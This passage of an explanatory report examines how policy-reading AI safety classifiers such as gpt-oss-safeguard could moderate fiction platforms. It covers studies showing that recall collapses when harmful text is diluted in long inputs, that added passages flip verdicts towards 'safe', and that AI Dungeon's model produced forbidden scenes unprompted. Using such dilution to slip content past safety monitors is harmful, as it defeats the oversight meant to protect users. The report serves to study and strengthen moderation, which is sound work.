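| ShieldGemma, 9 billion weights | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard lost only about two percentage points between 256 words and the length of a long chapter, while Llama Guard 4 lost most of its ability to find the harmful text. This gives gpt-oss-safeguard a strong advantage for a platform that judges one chapter at a time. At 32,768 words, about a third of a typical novel, it also missed a substantial share of the harmful text. Part of this decline came from the 6.5% of its outputs at that length that had no readable verdict, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors.

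To find out why length matters, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole text with copies of the harmful sample. Averaged over the 15 classifiers, recall fell from 85% on the shortest texts to 68% on the longest. With the Wikipedia filler, it fell from 76% to 25%. Dilution, the shrinking share of the text that was harmful, therefore reduced recall more than length itself did.

They traced this in six of the classifiers by measuring attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the model's next token. When a classifier produced its verdict, the share of attention on the harmful sample was three to five times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. Splitting the texts into chunks raised the six classifiers' average score by 22%.

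In Chen and colleagues' test, a harmful text stood out from the encyclopedia articles on other subjects around it, but a forbidden scene in a horror novel may resemble the permitted scenes around it. This could make the scene harder to find or lead a classifier to flag the permitted scenes as well. gpt-oss-safeguard already flagged about 20% of the harmless samples at every length. These samples came from safety benchmarks, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary chapters, but it is high enough that a platform has reason to measure its own rate before automating anything.

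### When extra text changes the verdict

Even a small amount of harmless text can change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that look up documents before answering. Three versions of Llama Guard and the two original gpt-oss models judged 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related passages from Wikipedia. The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the classifiers judged chatbots' answers instead of requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

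Passages chosen at random also changed verdicts. They caused fewer changes than related passages in three of the five classifiers that judged requests, but more in Llama Guard 4. Neither kind of passage should have changed a verdict, because the request stayed the same.

The extra text mostly pushed the classifiers towards "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with harmless requests, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two thirds of those changes corrected a false positive. Thirty quiet chapters in a novel might similarly keep a classifier from wrongly flagging a permitted fight scene, but they might also make it miss a forbidden one.

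One passage caused most of the changes, and further passages added few. She and her colleagues take this as a sign that length is not the main cause. Their result is still compatible with Chen and colleagues' explanation, because even one passage of 1,000 characters or more makes a request of a sentence or two a small part of the input.

Two remedies helped only a little. High reasoning effort reduced the verdict changes for the larger gpt-oss model by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. At high effort, the smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, which supports the suspicion that missing verdicts lowered gpt-oss-safeguard's score in Capital One's test. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced the changes for several of them, but for four of the five that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes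 were from right to wrong.

The study by She and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which might be steadier because it was trained on policies. Their results are still a reason to be careful with running summaries, since a summary is also extra text. A platform could include the list of facts only for rules that need it, such as those on characters' ages, and judge how graphically wounds are described from the chapter alone.

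### False flags over a whole novel

A low error rate per chapter can become a high one per book. If a classifier wrongly flags a permitted chapter with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a novel of n chapters is:

P(at least one false flag) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of permitted chapters, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one chapter of a permitted 50-chapter novel is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. At 5% per chapter, the chance would be 92.3%. To keep it below 5%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one permitted chapter in a thousand.

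The more forbidden chapters a novel contains, the more likely a classifier also is to flag at least one. If it catches 80% of forbidden chapters and a novel contains three, that chance is 99.2%, again assuming independence.

In practice, a classifier's errors on different chapters of a novel are correlated, because the chapters share a narrator, a setting and a vocabulary. If the classifier mistakes a field surgeon's work for gratuitous gore in chapter 4, it is likely to do so again in chapter 5. An invented word, an ambiguous rule or a mistake in a running summary can mislead it throughout the book.

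Suppose a platform has 100 permitted novels of 50 chapters each, and its classifier wrongly flags 50 of the 5,000 chapters. If the errors were independent, about 40 novels would have at least one false flag. If they all fell on five novels about field hospitals, with ten in each, those five would have a fifth of their chapters flagged and the other 95 would have none. The error rate per chapter is 1% in both cases, so the platform should also count false flags by book and by genre.

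Different classifiers can also make the same mistakes, which limits the value of checking one against another. In the study of five-sentence passages, all 11 classifiers misjudged some of the same texts. In one of these texts, a medical student has to pay his tuition with a corpse, and his classmates have dug up nearly every body in the cemeteries. None of the three readers thought it needed a warning for death, but every classifier labeled it as needing one.

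### A test on stories

A useful test of gpt-oss-safeguard would start with stories by human writers who had agreed to take part. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) describes how researchers checked six models' answers about restricted books for warnings such as "mature content". A classifier might similarly judge a notorious novel by what people have written about it, so little-known works would be best. Researchers could look for candidates in existing collections such as the one in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), which covers 306,111 AO3 works with the same 36 warnings. But those labels come from authors' tags, so moderators would have to label the stories again.

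Three moderators would read each work in full and label every chapter under a written policy, without seeing the classifier's verdicts. The researchers would separately report the chapters on which the moderators disagreed, so that nobody blamed the classifier for an unclear rule.

The test would also need pairs of chapters that differ in one respect. The narrator's cruelty would be ironic in one version of a scene and endorsed by the book in the other. A character's age would appear in the same chapter or seventeen chapters earlier. A killing would take place on the page or behind a locked door, and the gang novel would end with the brother's body or a celebration. If the classifier gave both versions the same verdict when the policy required different ones, the researchers would know which difficulty had caused the error.

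The classifier would judge each chapter by itself, then with a list of facts, and then as part of the whole text. It would do this under two policies, one that permits the chapter and one that forbids it. Llama Guard 4 and a recent general-purpose model would judge the same chapters for comparison, as far as their input limits allowed. Repeated runs would show how many verdicts changed by chance.

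The sample would have to be fairly large. If gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 permitted chapters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Those chapters should come from 1,000 different books, since fifty chapters of one war novel would mostly measure how the classifier handles that novel. A separate set of perhaps 100 complete novels would show how often a whole book gets through without a false flag. That figure could then be compared with the 60.5% expected if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1% per chapter.

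## Running the classifier on a platform

A classifier that does well in such a test could still do damage on a platform, because its effects also depend on which texts the platform checks, when it checks them and what it does after a flag. Latitude got several of these decisions wrong in 2021, when it hurriedly put a filter on AI Dungeon players' private stories.

### AI Dungeon in 2021

AI Dungeon started in December 2019 with an early OpenAI language model and moved to the much more capable GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, the game's developer. Erotica became a popular use of the game. Latitude's own early filters were crude. One replaced the word "rape" with "respect" for a while. Another,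 an optional safe mode, hid the AI's suggestions if they contained certain words, and some players thought it improved the erotica by making the AI use euphemisms.

In spring 2021, an OpenAI monitoring system found that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write sexual scenes involving children, and OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes instead that it learned players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then prohibited this content. Latitude agreed with the ban but had very little time to build its own filter, and the alternative was OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

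Utah Business reported that Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April without telling players. Some began to see "The AI doesn't know what to say", and one complained that he could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle was flagged right after a swear word. In another story, the filter stopped the same player, who was playing a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. TechSpot found that the filter had flagged a question about a "green-jacket-wearing British boy". Players also posted screenshots of scenes that the filter should have caught but missed.

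The wrong flags annoyed people, but staff review of private stories angered them more. Latitude announced that its staff read flagged content to improve the filter, enforce the rules and comply with the law. It later explained on Discord, a chat service, that a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong. If the flag looked right, the reviewer "may look at the user's other stories" for further violations. One player, who had used the game to work through their own childhood abuse, compared this to finding "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

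A security flaw made the privacy problem worse. The player who discovered it downloaded several hundred thousand adventures, and 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words that suggested explicit sex. Latitude's staff might therefore open many stories that the writers would especially want to keep private.

The filter could also ban players automatically, and it banned some by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text the AI had written. Players found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe data. The game kept producing forbidden scenes that nobody had asked for.

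AI Dungeon's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. A rival service, NovelAI, gained more than 6,000 members on its Discord server within days, before it had a product.

In August 2021, Latitude and OpenAI agreed that requests which triggered OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead of being blocked, according to a Latitude announcement quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. The player could continue, but the replies came more slowly. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month. It has since changed its main AI provider and encrypted the stories it stores.

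### What a better classifier would have fixed

Flagging the laptop and missing the scenes were both classifier errors. The filter apparently reacted to a phrase that often describes a child's age without checking what it described here. A policy-reading classifier would probably have avoided this. Its policy could define a minor as a person under 18, limit the rule to sexual content, and list the laptop and the goodbye hug as examples of permitted content.

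Correct flags led Latitude's staff to read a player's other private stories, so even a perfect classifier would not have kept them out. It also would not have helped a player whose forbidden scene was written by the AI, because the scene did break the rule and Latitude banned the player without establishing who wrote it. AI Dungeon's software can identify the words the player typed, so Latitude could have had the classifier judge the player's moves separately from the AI's continuations.

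Automatic bans would have been a mistake even with a very accurate filter. Suppose a player makes 50 harmless moves a day, and the filter wrongly flags one harmless move in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in 30 days is 1 − 0.999^1500, or about 78%. If the first flag triggered a ban, most harmless daily players would lose their accounts within a month. If it only made the AI write another continuation, they would hardly notice.

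AI Dungeon now works roughly this way. The filter chooses from several continuations, and players aren't penalized for what they do in private play. If no continuation passes, the game displays a message with ways to continue, and humans never review these cases. Latitude also sends the AI's output to an outside company, Hive, for a safety score. AI Dungeon compares that score with a threshold the player has chosen, so the same fight scene can reach one player and not another.

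Generating several candidates makes wrong flags less disruptive, but it also gives forbidden text more chances to get through. Let the filter wrongly reject 10% of permitted continuations and miss 10% of forbidden ones, with independent errors. For three candidates:

P(all three permitted candidates fail) = 0.1^3 = 0.1%

P(at least one of three forbidden candidates passes) = 1 − 0.9^3 = 27.1%

With a single candidate, both figures would be 10%. The second calculation applies when the story so far leads the AI to write forbidden text every time. Three continuations of the same scene are similar, so the filter's errors on them would be correlated and the true figures would be less extreme. A service could reduce the risk by withholding all the candidates whenever most fail.

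Human judgement comes in at publication, when a creator can dispute the AI's age rating. It fits better there than in private play, because the creator has already chosen to let strangers read the text.

### Before generation, at publication or after a report

A platform can run a classifier at several points, and each gives it different text to judge.

| Point of the check | Text available | Who waits | Effect of a wrong flag |
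|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI writes | The player's move and the story so far | The player | The player must rephrase a harmless move |
| After the AI writes, before display | A candidate continuation | The player | The service tries another candidate |
| At publication | A chapter or a whole scenario | The writer | The platform delays, rerates or removes permitted work |
| After a reader's report | The work and the reader's complaint | The reader who complained | A moderator reads permitted work, or the platform removes it |

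Checking a player's move before generation avoids spending compute on a forbidden scene, but the move often doesn't show what the scene will contain. "I follow him into the cellar" could lead to a murder or a harmless conversation. A service can check the move for direct requests for forbidden content and check the continuation for everything else.

A platform can flag private text without stopping the user. OpenAI may warn a ChatGPT user, block the reply, or prevent the user from sharing the chat. A story service could use the last option for private adventures that break only its publication rules.

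According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, platforms that host other people's work typically compare each upload with a database of known violations and publish whatever does not match, usually within seconds. They later rely on classifiers and users' reports to find other violations. Matching can catch a removed chapter that somebody reposts unchanged, but not violations in new fiction. A chapter can usually wait a few minutes, so a fiction platform could run a policy-reasoning classifier before publication. It would also have to check each edit, or a writer could post a harmless chapter and replace it with a prohibited one the next day.

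Checking chapters only after readers report them makes the classifier's flags much more reliable, because a larger share of the chapters it checks break a rule. The classifier in the first section catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted chapters, which gave it a precision of about 15% when 1% of chapters broke a rule. If readers report 1,000 chapters and 30% of them break a rule, it would make 270 correct flags and 35 wrong ones, a precision of 89%. The real figure would probably be lower, since a permitted chapter that upset a reader is likely to be harder to judge than an average one. Under this approach, a violation also stays up until somebody reports it.

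Comments under a story need separate treatment because they are real people's speech. Readers often quote a villain to condemn him. Bernard (2025) reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* that Kristina Gligoric and colleagues found that language models typically misclassified such counterspeech as the speech it quoted in at least 15% to 20% of cases. The error rate fell substantially when the models reasoned step by step. A platform with limited computing power might therefore use reasoning on comments that contain quotations and a fixed classifier on the rest.

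### Prefilters and delayed checks

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and computing power to run on everything a platform receives. The company runs its own Safety Reasoner on content flagged by fast prefilters. These prefilters have high recall because the Safety Reasoner can correct a wrong flag but doesn't receive the content they miss.

If a prefilter catches 95% of violations and the judge, the slower classifier, catches 90% of those it receives, the combined recall is:

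0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%

The table applies this to 10,000 chapters, 100 of which break a rule. It assumes that the prefilter also forwards 20% of permitted chapters, that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the permitted chapters it receives, and that the two make their errors independently.

| | Judge alone | Prefilter, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chapters the judge reads | 10,000 | 2,075 |
| Violations caught | 90 | 85.5 |
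| Permitted chapters flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | 15% | 46% |

The prefilter cuts the judge's work by 79% and loses four or five violations. The drop in wrong flags would probably be smaller in practice, because the two classifiers' errors would overlap.

A prefilter for fiction also needs texts of a suitable length. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 missed most harmful texts at the length of a long chapter. At the rates they measured, a prefilter followed by a judge with 90% recall would catch 50% of violations if the platform split chapters into pieces of about 256 words, and 8% if it did not. A lower threshold might raise both figures. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free service that could prefilter for violence or sexual content, but not for AO3's tagging rules or JanitorAI's rule about the undead.

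A platform cannot easily measure what its prefilter misses. In the example, only five of the 7,925 chapters that the prefilter passes break a rule. A moderator who read a random sample of 500 would probably find none of the five. The moderator would find more violations by reading chapters that scored just below the threshold and any that readers later reported.

OpenAI also saves time by running Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases. The user receives the output without waiting, and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds a problem. In an AI story service, the player would read the next paragraph while the classifier judged it, and a violation might stop the story one move later. This suits rules where a few seconds of exposure to a violation does little harm. For sexual content involving children, a service would want to finish the check before displaying anything.

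Even with these savings, careful checking can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI tends to check new models most heavily, so the 16% is probably not typical of an established product.

### The cost of checking one novel

Platforms can pay a hosting company to run the classifier. Groq, for example, hosts the smaller safeguard model, and its page *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* includes sample code and a sample policy. The policy is written to detect attempts to manipulate a chatbot and lists certain role-playing scenarios as violations, so a story service should adapt it before using it.

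Hosting companies usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The estimates below assume round, illustrative prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, not any company's quoted prices. The novel has 50 chapters of 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens each. A 450-token policy goes with every chapter, and the model writes 200 tokens at low reasoning effort or 1,600 at high effort, close to the averages Capital One's researchers measured.

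| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chapter once, low effort | 222,500 | 10,000 | 2.7 cents |
| Each chapter once, high effort | 222,500 | 80,000 | 6.2 cents |
| Three runs per chapter with a 200-token policy each, low effort | 630,000 | 30,000 | 7.8 cents |
| The whole story so far with each new chapter, low effort | 5,122,500 | 10,000 | 52 cents |

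The last method is expensive because the platform pays to process the first chapter 50 times. It also requires a model that accepts such long inputs. A list of facts such as the characters' ages would add a few hundred tokens per chapter and cost far less.

At the same prices, one low-effort check of 10,000 chapters would cost about $5.50, but the moderators' time would cost far more. If the classifier flags 585 of those chapters, as in the first section's example, and a moderator needs ten minutes to read each one, the review takes 97.5 hours and costs $1,950 at $20 an hour. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would save $1,320, which would easily pay for high effort or a second classifier if either achieved that reduction.

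These figures weaken the financial case for a prefilter on a site like Wattpad. For every 10,000 chapters, the prefilter would save a little over $4 and miss four or five violations. Even if prices were ten times as high, a platform might prefer to catch the violations.

Checks during play cost more relative to the amount of text produced. If a player makes 200 moves in a session, the service might check three candidates of 150 tokens for each move. Every check also includes the 450-token policy and 200 tokens of reasoning, so the story accounts for less than a fifth of the tokens. The session costs about 9.6 cents, over three times as much as the novel, but produces less than a sixth as much finished text. Daily sessions like this would cost the service $2.88 a month per player. A free prefilter that forwarded one candidate in 20 would reduce the monthly cost to about 14 cents. It would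 also spare the player most of the delays, which can last several seconds per check.

### Reasons and appeals

According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to tell users about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a chapter, and explain them in a "statement of reasons". Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database. Article 20 of the Act does not allow platforms to decide complaints solely by automated means.

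A policy-reading classifier can help with the first duty because it can name the rule that a chapter broke. Since a raw reasoning trace can contain invented rules, the platform could have its staff write one explanation for each rule and use the classifier only to choose the rule and quote the sentence at issue. For Pell's injury in the worked policy, the notice might read:

> Chapter 4 describes how a wound sounds ("a sound like a boot leaving mud"). Rule V1 does not allow this in Teen stories. You can change the sentence, rate the story Mature or ask a moderator to review the decision.

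Simple software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the chapter before the notice goes out.

Under the second duty, a platform cannot settle an appeal by having the classifier judge the chapter again and accepting the result. The classifier would tend to repeat its mistake anyway. A moderator who reads the chapter before seeing the classifier's verdict is less likely to be swayed by it.

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *User Appeals* adds that appeals can show how well users understand the rules. If many writers appeal V1 decisions because they thought the rule covered only gore, the platform may need to revise the definition of wound detail, even if the classifier applied it correctly.

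A low number of successful appeals does not prove a classifier is accurate. Suppose a platform automatically removes the 585 flagged chapters, 495 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wrongly treated writers appeals and wins. The platform would reverse about 50 decisions, or 8.5% of its removals, even though 85% were wrong. Appeal figures can also be hard to interpret when a company classes many appeals as invalid. Automattic's *Report Appeals* records 161 appeals over decisions on users' reports at Tumblr in the first half of 2025. The company approved none but classed 159 as invalid, so the figures are almost no evidence of how often the original decisions were right. To find its error rate, a platform has to review a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

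JanitorAI may remove content without warning, and its guidelines state that moderation labels "are not subject to semantic dispute". It may remove a character with a vague or contradictory age under "Minor Content" even if nothing confirms that the character is a child. A creator who received that label could take it as an accusation, when the problem was an inconsistent biography. A separate label for unclear ages would show the creator what to fix.

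Episode Interactive, Pocket Gems' story service, began automatically emailing authors the outcome of a review and any changes they need to make. It also added milder measures for stories that break its guidelines. Previously, it could only suspend them.

### How people receive a machine's explanation

People generally trust automated moderators less than human ones, according to several studies published since 2022 that Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School summarised at a 2025 conference. Bernard reports that Katsaros and his collaborators then tested language models as moderators and as explainers of moderation decisions, asking participants to imagine that a platform had removed their post. The participants again rated AI moderators below human ones, but a model that explained the decision and the platform's rules could increase their trust.

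The University of Melbourne's *The GAIM Project* found similar doubts in four workshops about AI moderation in multiplayer games. Many participants found the AI's reasoning and appeal processes unclear, and thought AI was better suited to assisting human moderators than to making important decisions alone. A study of generative AI products described by the University of Chicago recommends meaningful feedback, a way to appeal, and warnings rather than outright blocks.

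None of this research tested novelists who had had a chapter removed. A clear explanation can also make a wrong decision more persuasive, and a writer who reads a fluent account of how she glorified violence may give up an appeal she would have won. The safest use for a model is therefore to answer questions about decisions that a person has made or checked. It can explain what V1 means by wound detail and how to appeal, without defending the decision.

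### Wattpad's enforcement

In early April 2024, Wattpad announced new moderation tools that would find violations "faster and at a larger scale than was possible before". It assured users that its teams would act only on real violations, though no moderation system can guarantee that.

*Wattpad Purge 2024*, an entry in the fan-written wiki Fanlore, collects the reactions. Writers reported sudden removals, including of stories that had been on the site for ten years, and could see no pattern. One said Wattpad had removed a book by a member of its own Creators program. A Reddit discussion of Wattpad's "New AI Review System" began on 4 April, 11 days before the higher age of consent took effect, so the new age rule cannot easily explain the first complaints. The tools had probably begun to apply older rules to stories that nobody had checked before.

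The complaints do not show how often Wattpad was wrong, because writers who lost stories had the most reason to post, and some of the stories may have broken the rules for years. But they point to a risk in running a new classifier on an old archive. If a platform with a million permitted stories wrongly removed 1% of them, 10,000 writers would lose work at almost the same time, and the appeals would overwhelm its staff. The platform could instead check the archive in stages and have moderators review a sample from each stage before removing any stories.

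Wattpad's transparency report for 2025 covers February to December. The company's automated tools can detect violations and act on them, and it explains its decisions to affected users. Writers and people who reported a story can appeal to Wattpad's human reviewers for six months. Wattpad offers these appeals worldwide, although only about one in seven of its monthly users is in the EU. This policy is more generous than Wattpad's older statement that "we don't debate content violations, we remove them."

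According to the European Commission, DSA reports must include the accuracy and error rate of a platform's automated moderation. Wattpad's web summary gives neither, so a writer who wants them has to consult the full report. A single error rate could still combine results for spam, which is easy to detect, with results for novels, and it would not show whether the tools made most of their mistakes in one genre.

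An EU user who loses an appeal at Wattpad can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA, but not every such body will accept it. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no fiction platform.

### Who has adopted policy-reading classifiers

As of December 2026, no fiction platform appears to have published an account of using a policy-reading classifier. The closest detailed account comes from Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and the pictures they make with them. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai says it began 2025 with text-matching rules that covered 18,000 concepts and their variations. For each new problem, a developer had to write and release a change, which took days.

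In March 2025, Civitai added a model that scans generated images and began to use Moonbounce, a service that applies written policies. Civitai's policy staff could now edit a rule and test it on hundreds of images before putting it into use. A month later, payment companies required several new content categories. Civitai writes that it introduced them within hours and that its old system would have needed weeks of engineering.

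404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* independently confirms that payment companies pushed Civitai into new bans, including one on depictions of self-harm. Civitai is the only source for how fast the change was made, and it published no error rates. A quick rule change can also spread a mistake quickly, so testing before release matters more than the hours saved.

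Civitai also has its users check ratings in a game called Knights of New Order, which produces millions of ratings a month. A fiction platform could ask readers whether a chapter suits its rating. The platform would need to check their answers, since readers might mark down stories they disliked. But the answers could eventually provide enough labelled examples to train a specialised classifier.

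JanitorAI may already use a policy-reading classifier on fiction. Amplify Partners writes that JanitorAI uses Moonbounce to track the characters its users create and to look for unacceptable content in chats as they happen. It describes Moonbounce as combining a structured policy language with language models that can apply a new policy within minutes. Amplify is an investor in Moonbounce, and its post contains no measurements from JanitorAI. A press release reproduced by AI Spectrum India also names Dippy as a Moonbounce customer.

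Larger companies have gone further with content other than fiction. Discord was among the early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard. Meta now uses language models to enforce its content policies. According to The Decoder, Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer errors than human moderators and catch 10% more violations. One employee says the models still remove harmless posts and are being rolled out too fast for proper oversight. Neither Meta's figures nor the employee's complaint concerns fiction, where the models would have to judge far longer texts.
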